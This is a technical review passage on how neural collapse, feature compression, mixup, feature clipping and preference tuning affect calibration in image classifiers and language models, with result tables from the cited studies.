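The main comparison uses $\gamma=1$, which makes all phases equally long. Wang and Zhang divided the ResNet-18 into 11 groups and trained it for 350 epochs, so each phase lasted about 32 epochs. A larger $\gamma$ freezes the top group sooner. By the formula, that group trains for 57 epochs at $\gamma=0.75$ and 17 at $\gamma=1.25$, although the paper's text swaps the two numbers. At $\gamma=0$ the method becomes ordinary training.

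The results on CIFAR-100 were:

| Network and training | Accuracy | Recalibrated ECE | Loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, weight decay 0.0001 | 73.8% | 2.61% | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18, weight decay 0.0005 | 77.3% | 4.60% | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18, weight decay 0.0005, freezing | 75.5% | 0.93% | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, weight decay 0.0001 | 74.6% | 2.73% | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, weight decay 0.0005 | 78.1% | 4.04% | 0.87 |
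| ResNet-50, weight decay 0.0005, freezing | 74.2% | 1.09% | 0.89 |

Comparing networks with the same weight decay isolates the effect of freezing. Freezing cut recalibrated ECE by about three quarters or more, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points in the ResNet-18 and 3.9 in the ResNet-50. In the ResNet-50, the loss after scaling was also slightly higher with freezing, so by that measure the network without freezing gave better probabilities.

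The two ResNet-50s with almost equal accuracy are better evidence for the method. After scaling, the one with freezing had an ECE of 1.09% and a loss of 0.89, compared with 2.73% and 0.96 for the one without. A difference in overall logit scale cannot explain either gap, and the network without freezing was slightly more accurate.

Freezing also changed the layers as Wang and Zhang intended. Recalibrated ECE no longer rose sharply towards the top, and the step from the 15th to the 17th layer of the ResNet-18 now added 2.36 percentage points of accuracy. Features still became more compressed with depth, but the strength of weight decay had little effect on the amount of compression. The results fit the explanation that weight decay harms recalibration by letting the top layers compress features too far, because blocking that compression should then remove most of its effect.

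Wang and Zhang interpret their results to mean that the lower layers learn more useful features when the classifier above them is weak, meaning not trained for too long. In a related experiment, Jordahn and Olmos trained the feature layers and the classification layers of wide residual networks and vision transformers separately. This improved calibration significantly and left accuracy about the same.

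But besides limiting compression, freezing stops the final layer from changing after about 32 epochs, long before the period in which Mukhoti and colleagues saw the last layer's weights grow. That should restrain the logits, and freezing the top layers earlier did improve raw ECE as well. All these figures are averages over correct and incorrect predictions, so they do not show whether the remaining errors became less confident or moved away from the wrong class means.

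### Why more compression can hurt when full collapse would not

These results seem to conflict with complete collapse, where a single temperature can reduce ECE to zero. Both can be true if recalibrated ECE rises with compression at first, then falls as collapse nears completion.

Take a two-class network and 1,000 test images. It classifies 800 clear images with 98% accuracy and 200 ambiguous ones with 70% accuracy. With loose clusters, suppose that the logit margins are 3.89 and 0.85, which give exactly the right confidence. Partial compression then pulls the ambiguous images towards the class means, and the margins become 6 and 4. After full collapse, all the margins are equal. Accuracy stays the same throughout, and in each case the temperature is the one that minimises the loss:

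| Features | Confidence, clear images | Confidence, ambiguous images | Recalibrated ECE | Loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose clusters | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.201 |
| Partly compressed | 0.95 | 0.88 | 5.9% | 0.232 |
| Fully collapsed | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0% | 0.269 |

In the partly compressed network, no single temperature calibrates both groups. The best one leaves the clear images slightly underconfident and the ambiguous images, strongly overconfident, and the ambiguous images account for 60 of the 76 errors. Full collapse merges the two groups, so ECE returns to zero once confidence matches the overall accuracy of 92.4%.

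The loss after scaling rises at every step, so it reflects damage that ECE does not show at the end. For a similar reason, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues warn in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* that post-processing can change calibration without improving the model.

Trained networks keep some within-class spread, particularly on test images, so Wang and Zhang's networks may all lie in the range where further compression raises recalibrated ECE. Recalibrated ECE did not fall at the strongest weight decay, but the study did not measure NC1, so it is unclear how close the networks came to collapse.

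### Mixup and the space between clusters

Mixup changes the features through the training data. It blends pairs of training images and their labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The share $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, and all values are equally likely when $\alpha=1$. An image made of 60% cat and 40% dog has a target of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The network therefore trains on inputs between classes, with low-confidence targets.

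*Pushing Boundaries* (Fisher, Meng and Papyan, 2024) examined how training with mixup affects the last-layer features of a wide residual network and a vision transformer on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Blends of two images from the same class collapsed into tight clusters aligned with the class's weight vector, in the symmetric arrangement of ordinary neural collapse. Blends of different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary, with evenly mixed images near the middle. In networks trained without mixup, the same blended images were scattered irregularly between the classes.

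Fisher and colleagues find a similar pattern in a version of the free-feature model. They assume that the weight vectors already have the symmetric arrangement and prove that the best features for a blend of two inputs from the same class do not depend on $\lambda$. For a blend of two classes, the best features are a combination of those classes' weight vectors that changes with $\lambda$. Mixup therefore still allows collapse within a class, and it arranges the features of two-class blends in an orderly way between the clusters.

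Fisher and colleagues use this geometry to explain why mixup can improve calibration. As $\lambda$ approaches 0.5, the features move along the channel and confidence drops. Small variations in the features also become more likely to push an image across the boundary, so accuracy drops with confidence. Fisher and colleagues expect some test images to behave like noisy versions of these mixup blends. If so, a misclassified image would often land in a channel instead of in a wrong cluster.

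The argument depends on that expectation, because the plots show only training data. The calibration results on CIFAR-10 are also mixed:

| Network | Accuracy, no mixup | Accuracy, $\alpha=1$ | ECE, no mixup | ECE, $\alpha=0.4$ | ECE, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 96.2% | 97.3% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Vision transformer | 86.9% | 92.6% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

With mixup at $\alpha=1$, the wide residual network had an ECE of 7.7%, much higher than without mixup, even though Fisher and colleagues found the channels there too. Overconfidence cannot contribute more to ECE than the error rate, which was only 2.7% on the test images, so most of the ECE must come from underconfidence. This is a problem of scale, and a temperature below 1 could reduce it.

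Mixup does less well when networks are compared after temperature scaling. In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained with and without mixup on four datasets, using four sizes of ResNet and three values of $\alpha$. Mixup gave the lower raw ECE in nearly 60% of cases, but the higher ECE after temperature scaling in about 82%. The exceptions include the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where mixup at $\alpha=1$ lowered the post-scaling ECE from 2.56% to 1.25%.

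Wang and colleagues then separated the effects of blending images and blending labels. Two variants kept ordinary labels: one blended only images of the same class, and the other blended images but not labels. Both had a much lower recalibrated ECE than two variants with softened labels. They conclude that the softened labels cause the harm, in the same way as label smoothing. However, the variants with ordinary labels were always less accurate than full mixup, so changing the labels also changed what the networks learned.

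### Removing information after training

Feature clipping appears to contradict the idea that lost information harms calibration, because it discards information and calibration improves. Tao, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration*, leave the trained weights alone and cap every entry of the feature vector:

$$\tilde h_l=\max(\min(h_l,c),-c)$$

They choose the threshold $c$ to minimise the loss on held-out images, just as engineers choose a temperature.

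Tao and colleagues got the idea of clipping features from comparing a ResNet-50's confident errors on CIFAR-10 with its confident correct predictions, using a confidence cut-off of 0.95 for both. About 30% of the sampled features had clearly larger average values for the errors, and the errors' feature values also varied more. Clipping at a suitable level should therefore remove more from the errors' features. To support this, they prove that clipping has a larger effect on the entropy of features that vary more, if feature values follow a normal distribution with negative values set to zero. The proof covers only the entropy of the features, so they measured the entropy of the predicted probabilities separately.

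Clipping raised average prediction entropy from 0.08 to 0.57 for the confident errors, and from 0.003 to 0.15 for the confident correct predictions. Temperature scaling would have a similar effect, because the errors were less certain to begin with. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a temperature of 2.5 to a ResNet-50 on the same dataset. In a rough two-class calculation that assigns every prediction its group's average entropy, that temperature raises 0.08 to about 0.44 and 0.003 to about 0.17. Clipping separates the groups somewhat more, but most of the difference can be explained without any special property of the errors' features.

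The calibration results support this reading:

| Network and dataset | ECE, original | Clipping | Temperature scaling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.34% | 1.10% | 1.39% | 1.22% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52% | 3.98% | 5.72% | 4.26% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.69% | 1.74% | 2.08% | 1.64% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 6.66% | 3.08% | 1.65% | 1.19% |

Clipping shortens feature vectors and so usually shrinks the logits. On the two CIFAR datasets, temperature scaling alone achieved around nine tenths of the improvement from clipping. However, clipping affects images with large feature values more than others, whereas temperature scaling treats all images alike. Using both methods gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling alone in all four cases.

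Clipping barely changed accuracy, which went from 95.05% to 94.93% in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and from 76.70% to 76.74% in the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50. The clipping threshold $c$ affects calibration far more than accuracy. At $c=0.15$, the CIFAR-10 network kept about the same accuracy, but its ECE exceeded 25%, which Tao and colleagues attribute to underconfidence. In a large vision transformer that had no ImageNet predictions above 0.99 confidence, clipping only reduced ECE from 5.24% to 5.04%.

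Clipping and training-time compression can have opposite effects on calibration because they discard different information. Long training can remove the differences between an ambiguous image and a typical one, and no later step can restore them. Clipping trims large values that raise confidence but leaves enough of the pattern for the network to make nearly the same predictions. The total amount of information in the features therefore predicts calibration poorly.

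### Restricting the features for each class

RelCal reduces what the final layer can use during training. Ghosal, Hebbalaguppe and Manocha (2025), in *Better Features, Better Calibration*, start from the observation that whiskers matter for recognising a cat but not a snake. They score the relevance of feature $l$ to class $c$ as the size of its contribution to the logit:

$$r_{l,c}=|h_l\,W_{l,c}|$$

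For each feature, the method keeps only the classes with the highest scores and removes the other connections. Each class's logit is then the sum of its remaining scores plus the bias. For a ResNet-50, the cut-off is the 85th percentile, so with ten classes each feature contributes to about two of them.

Unlike Wang and Zhang, Ghosal and colleagues examined correct and incorrect predictions separately, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy training, RelCal lowered confidence on both correctly classified and misclassified test images, while loss fell on the misclassified images and rose on the others. ECE fell from 3.65% to 2.98%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 94.99% to 95.19%. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 12.54% to 9.34%.

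Smaller logits would produce the lower confidence on both groups. The weight norm was lower throughout training with RelCal, and Ghosal and colleagues attribute the better calibration to a form of weight regularisation. Their main comparisons do not include temperature scaling, so they do not show how much of the improvement would remain after correcting for the scale of the logits.

One control suggests that the choice of features matters too. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with focal loss, keeping the most relevant features gave an ECE of 2.45%, keeping random ones gave 8.74% and keeping the least relevant gave 11.73%. Focal loss without any restriction gave 5.51%, so removing connections at random made calibration worse. But keeping random or irrelevant features could also change accuracy and logit scale, and Ghosal and colleagues reported only calibration error for this comparison.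 They also didn't measure within-class spread, so RelCal could have made the clusters tighter or looser.

### How far the experiments identify a cause

Wang and Zhang's experiments give the best evidence that the top layers affect calibration, and not only through logit scale. On CIFAR-100, recalibrated ECE differed at nearly equal accuracy in both the layer-by-layer comparison and the freezing experiment. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with freezing had a lower loss after scaling than the standard network (0.163 against 0.180), with accuracies of 94.7% and 94.4%.

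The evidence that compression is the specific cause is weaker. Freezing changes how long the top layers train, which also changes their weights, the gradients they pass to lower layers, and the information they keep. Weight decay and freezing shifted the information estimates in the expected direction, but no experiment changed the amount of information while holding the other properties fixed.

The evidence that compression leads to confident errors is weaker still. A higher recalibrated ECE can come from overconfident errors, underconfident correct predictions or, as in the example with clear and ambiguous images, both. Mixup, clipping and RelCal do not show whether compression is responsible, because much of their effect on confidence could come from scale or softened labels. Wang and Zhang's networks would allow a more specific test if their margins were matched. If clustering causes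 the confidence, freezing should leave misclassified images farther from the predicted class mean, and the images that moved most should lose the most confidence.

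## Whether the explanation extends to large datasets and language models

Most of the networks described so far trained for dozens or hundreds of epochs on small images. Large models usually train on far more data and use each example only once or a few times. Clustering can explain their confident errors only if their features also cluster.

### Training on fresh data

Neural collapse appeared in networks that kept training on images they already classified correctly. A network that trains on each image only once never reaches that stage. Its loss on each image is computed before that image has been used in an update, so its training loss behaves like a test loss. The network always misclassifies some of the new images, and each confident error raises the loss that training minimizes.

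Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, separated the effect of repeating images from the effect of the amount of training. They used CIFAR-5m, which contains several million artificial images resembling CIFAR-10, and kept only the cars and trucks for their main experiments. One small vision transformer trained for 100 epochs on the same 10,000 images. Another received new images in every epoch, a million in all.

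With repeated images, the expected calibration error (ECE) on test images was below 5% for roughly the first thousand updates, although the test error was still above 20%. The network then became overconfident, and by the end of training its test ECE was close to its test error. An overconfident network's ECE can be close to its error only if its average confidence is close to 1, so the network must have been almost certain of nearly all its wrong predictions. With fresh images, test ECE stayed at or below about 5%.

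This comparison links repetition to overconfidence, but it does not show that clustering is the cause. Carrell and colleagues did not measure within-class spread, and they trained with little or no weight decay, so repetition could also have caused overconfidence by enlarging the logits.

### Larger datasets and longer training

Many practical classifiers are pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned for several epochs on a smaller one. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether collapse occurs in this setting. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds (photographs of land and water birds) and CelebA (celebrity faces, sorted by hair colour). They also fine-tuned the language model BERT on CivilComments (toxic and harmless online comments) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences that agree, conflict or do neither).

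NC1 on the training data fell during the first few epochs, then stayed roughly constant and did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. On all four datasets, it was within a factor of ten of NC1 on held-out data, so the training features were not dramatically more clustered than the held-out features.

The measurement has two weaknesses. First, Hill and colleagues used feature vectors with about 100,000 entries for the ResNet-50, 49 times the 2,048 that this network normally passes to its final layer. They therefore seem to have measured the features before the network averages them over positions in the image, and averaging can remove some of the scatter. Second, exact calculation is impractical with vectors this long, so Hill and colleagues estimated NC1 from three or ten random vectors. With only two classes, the standard error of such an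 estimate is at least about 45% of its value, even with ten vectors. A drop of several orders of magnitude would still be visible despite this error.

The study shows that ordinary fine-tuning can leave networks far from collapse. It did not measure confidence, so it does not show whether these networks still make confident errors.

Features also stay scattered on ImageNet. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* divides the typical distance of a training feature from its class mean by the length of that mean, and reports a ratio of about 0.33 on ImageNet and 0.00075 on MNIST. The ImageNet ratio may understate the scatter relative to the gaps between classes, because the means are not centred. If all class means share a large common component, they can be long and still lie close together.

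The paper gives two reasons for the difference. ImageNet is a harder task, with many more classes and more varied images. Practical training also hinders collapse, because early stopping shortens the final phase and data augmentation adds variation within each class. Features vary most in the classes with the lowest accuracy, so if clustering contributes to confident errors on ImageNet, its effect probably differs from class to class.

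These measurements do not contradict the proof by Súkeník and colleagues that collapse is globally optimal in deep regularised ResNets and transformers, because training may not reach a global optimum. The proof constructs a network in which separate groups of layers each move one training example into place, and ordinary training may not produce anything similar.

The result is also approximate at any finite depth. Under cross-entropy, the bound on the distance from collapse is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of blocks, so halving the bound takes about four times as many blocks. The theorem assumes that all classes are the same size and that each input has one correct label, and it does not cover new images. The long training runs that supported it used only small datasets.

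### Next-token prediction

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is the preceding text, called the context, and its classes are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The feature vector represents the context, and the final layer turns this vector into a probability for each token.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained 230 small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger models. The models had between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters. Next-token prediction violated all four of the usual conditions for collapse:

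| Usual condition | TinyStories models |
|---|---|
| At most one more class than the feature vector has entries | 29,233 tokens, but only 64 to 1,024 entries |
| Classes of equal size | About 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 |
| The same label for identical inputs | "Once upon a time" is followed by a comma in about three quarters of cases |
| Training far beyond zero error | 1 to 10 epochs |

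The third violation limits confidence directly. After "Once upon a time", the loss is lowest when the model gives the comma a probability of about 0.75. A probability closer to 1 would raise the average loss, so training does not push the logits for such a context to grow without limit.

Some properties of neural collapse still became stronger as the models grew, but its full geometry did not appear. The normalised spread within each token's contexts fell, especially in wider models, and the token means became more evenly distributed over the available directions. Predictions also agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule (NC4). However, the angles between token means did not become equal, and the weight vectors did not line up with the means of their tokens (NC3).

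Part of the fall in spread may come from longer feature vectors. Unlike NC1, Wu and Papyan's measure depends on vector length because it divides by an additional factor of the squared distance between means. Doubling the length of every feature vector would cut the measure to a quarter without tightening any cluster relative to the distances between means. The token means did get longer in wider models and with more training.

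Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found that a measure of this kind had created a false trend across model sizes in an earlier version of the same work. The new version instead splits the variance of the features into shares, which do not depend on length. It covers 14 pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Source of variation | Share of variance in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
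|---|---|---|
| Different contexts of the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories of tokens | 4–12% | 28% |

If the features had collapsed onto token means, the first row would be close to zero. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size. They came from Wikipedia text, but a sample from another text collection gave similar values.

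The categories did not tighten steadily during training either. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. It then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes that Abrahao followed.

Abrahao argues that this variation stores information the model needs, and proves a lower bound for categories of two tokens. Let $D$ be the average squared distance of the category's features from their overall mean, and let $I$ be the information that the context gives about which token comes next. If $\bar q$ is the average probability of the first token, and $R$ limits the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, then

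$$D\ge\frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I$$

If the correct token depends on the context, a language model cannot give every context the same features, because the final layer would then give every context the same probabilities.

The bound is weaker than the paper's title suggests. $D$ covers the contexts of both tokens, so two perfectly tight clusters, one for each token, would satisfy the bound. The proof rules out only merging the two tokens into one cluster, so the evidence against collapse within each token comes from the measured shares.

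Ambiguous openings are also less common than they seem, because most long contexts occur only once in the training data and so have only one next token. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this case with small transformers and artificial languages. In one language, each of 800 inputs combined a colour and a shape, and each of the eight combinations had its own label. By epoch 30 the features reflected shared colours and shapes, although the labels did not reward this. By epoch 10,000 the largest model had moved towards collapse, in which features depend only on the label.

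A transformer can approach collapse if every context has one answer and training continues long enough. A single pass over a huge text collection ends long before that point. Collapse would be more likely during fine-tuning for many epochs on a few thousand examples, although Hill and colleagues did not find it in BERT.

### Calibration of large image models

Some large image classifiers are now underconfident, the opposite of the problem that started this line of research. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested recent and older networks on ImageNet and found this in the recent ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the older model.

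Most of ConvNeXt's miscalibration was therefore a matter of scale. Hekler and colleagues mention extensive pretraining and stronger regularisation as features of the recent networks, but their comparison neither isolates a cause nor shows how confident the errors were. An underconfident network can still make confident errors if its confidence in correct predictions is low enough. On medical images, however, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether old or new.

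Models that answer questions about images can be overconfident too. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave every answer a confidence of about 0.999. On questions about COCO, a set of everyday photographs, 91.1% of its answers were correct and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.7%. On another dataset its ECE was 44.3%, which implies an accuracy of about 56%.

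Complete collapse would also give every prediction the same confidence, but the study did not examine the features, so the resemblance is only an analogy. According to the paper, the near-constant confidence may partly come from how token probabilities were combined over very short answers. A much smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, was strongly underconfident on COCO, with an accuracy of 92.2% and an ECE of 43.1%.

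Other studies measure the confidence expressed in a model's output, in words or numbers. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of the vision-language models it tested were overconfident by this measure, with an ECE above 25% in most settings. Because this confidence is part of the generated text rather than the probability of the answer, the geometry of the last layer does not directly explain it.

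Variation within classes can survive with little effect on confidence. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes an image model trained to match photographs of organisms with the names of their species. Differences between images of the same species remained after extensive training, which the paper takes as evidence against neural collapse. But these differences lay at right angles to the differences between species, so they would barely change which species looks most likely, or by how much.

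### Preference tuning

Language models often become overconfident after pretraining. Developers usually train a chat model further on human judgements of which of two responses is better. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies how this preference tuning affects models' answers to multiple-choice questions, where a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the letter of an answer.

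Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse", which has little in common with neural collapse despite the similar name. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. A model that matched human opinion would favour it by 70 to 30, but preference tuning can push the ratio much higher. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, so the model puts almost all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

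They tested two repairs, temperature scaling and fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with known answers:

| Model | ECE after preference tuning | After temperature scaling | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| OLMo 2-7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

A single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error, so much of the overconfidence came from the overall scale of the logits. The rest could come from clustering, but it could also arise if a model were more overconfident in some subjects than in others. Fine-tuning reduced this error more and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.0 percentage points, but the test questions came from the same three collections as the training questions.

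Xiao and colleagues chose the four models partly because they were poorly calibrated, so these figures do not represent chat models in general. They report that the official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated. They did not measure how the features changed, so preference collapse describes only the models' outputs. The features could also have clustered more tightly around the answer letters.

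### Uncertainty and correctness inside the model

If confident errors had the same internal representation as confident correct answers, the model's internal activity could not be used to tell them apart. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between the two kinds of answer within Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many components, with only a few active at a time.

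The models answered multiple-choice questions. An answer counted as confident if its entropy was in the lowest quarter, and uncertain if it was in the highest. Comparing confident correct answers with uncertain correct ones revealed components linked to uncertainty, and comparing the same confident correct answers with confident wrong ones revealed components linked to error. In Llama, 700 components were linked only to uncertainty, 255 only to error and 102 to both.

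Removing a single uncertainty component lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 10.2 percentage points, but removing 68% of the error components that Patel and colleagues tested, one at a time, made almost no difference. Those components may reflect something that accompanies errors, such as a difficult subject, without causing them. The error category is also unstable, because only 7.5% of Llama's error components stayed in it when the researchers split the answers at the median entropy instead.

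The components linked to both were more useful. Three of them, from a middle layer, predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.79. Llama could raise its accuracy from 62% to 81% by declining the questions that looked risky, while still answering 53% of all questions. The middle layers therefore contain information about errors, though the final feature vector may have lost some of it.

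Switching off 55 of these components raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. Patel and colleagues present this as an improvement, but an average entropy that low requires an average confidence of at least 0.81, 18 percentage points above the accuracy, so the model must have been badly overconfident. A small internal change can thus make a language model much more certain with little change in its accuracy.

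None of these language-model studies measured how close the features of wrong answers lie to the mean of the predicted class. Multiple-choice questions would make this measurement practical, because the answer letters form a small set of classes. Researchers could record the final feature vector for each question before and after preference tuning, and compute the mean for each letter from correctly answered questions. If clustering contributes to the overconfidence, the features of wrong answers should move closer to the mean of the chosen letter after tuning, and the answers whose features move most should gain the most confidence, even after a correction for logit scale.
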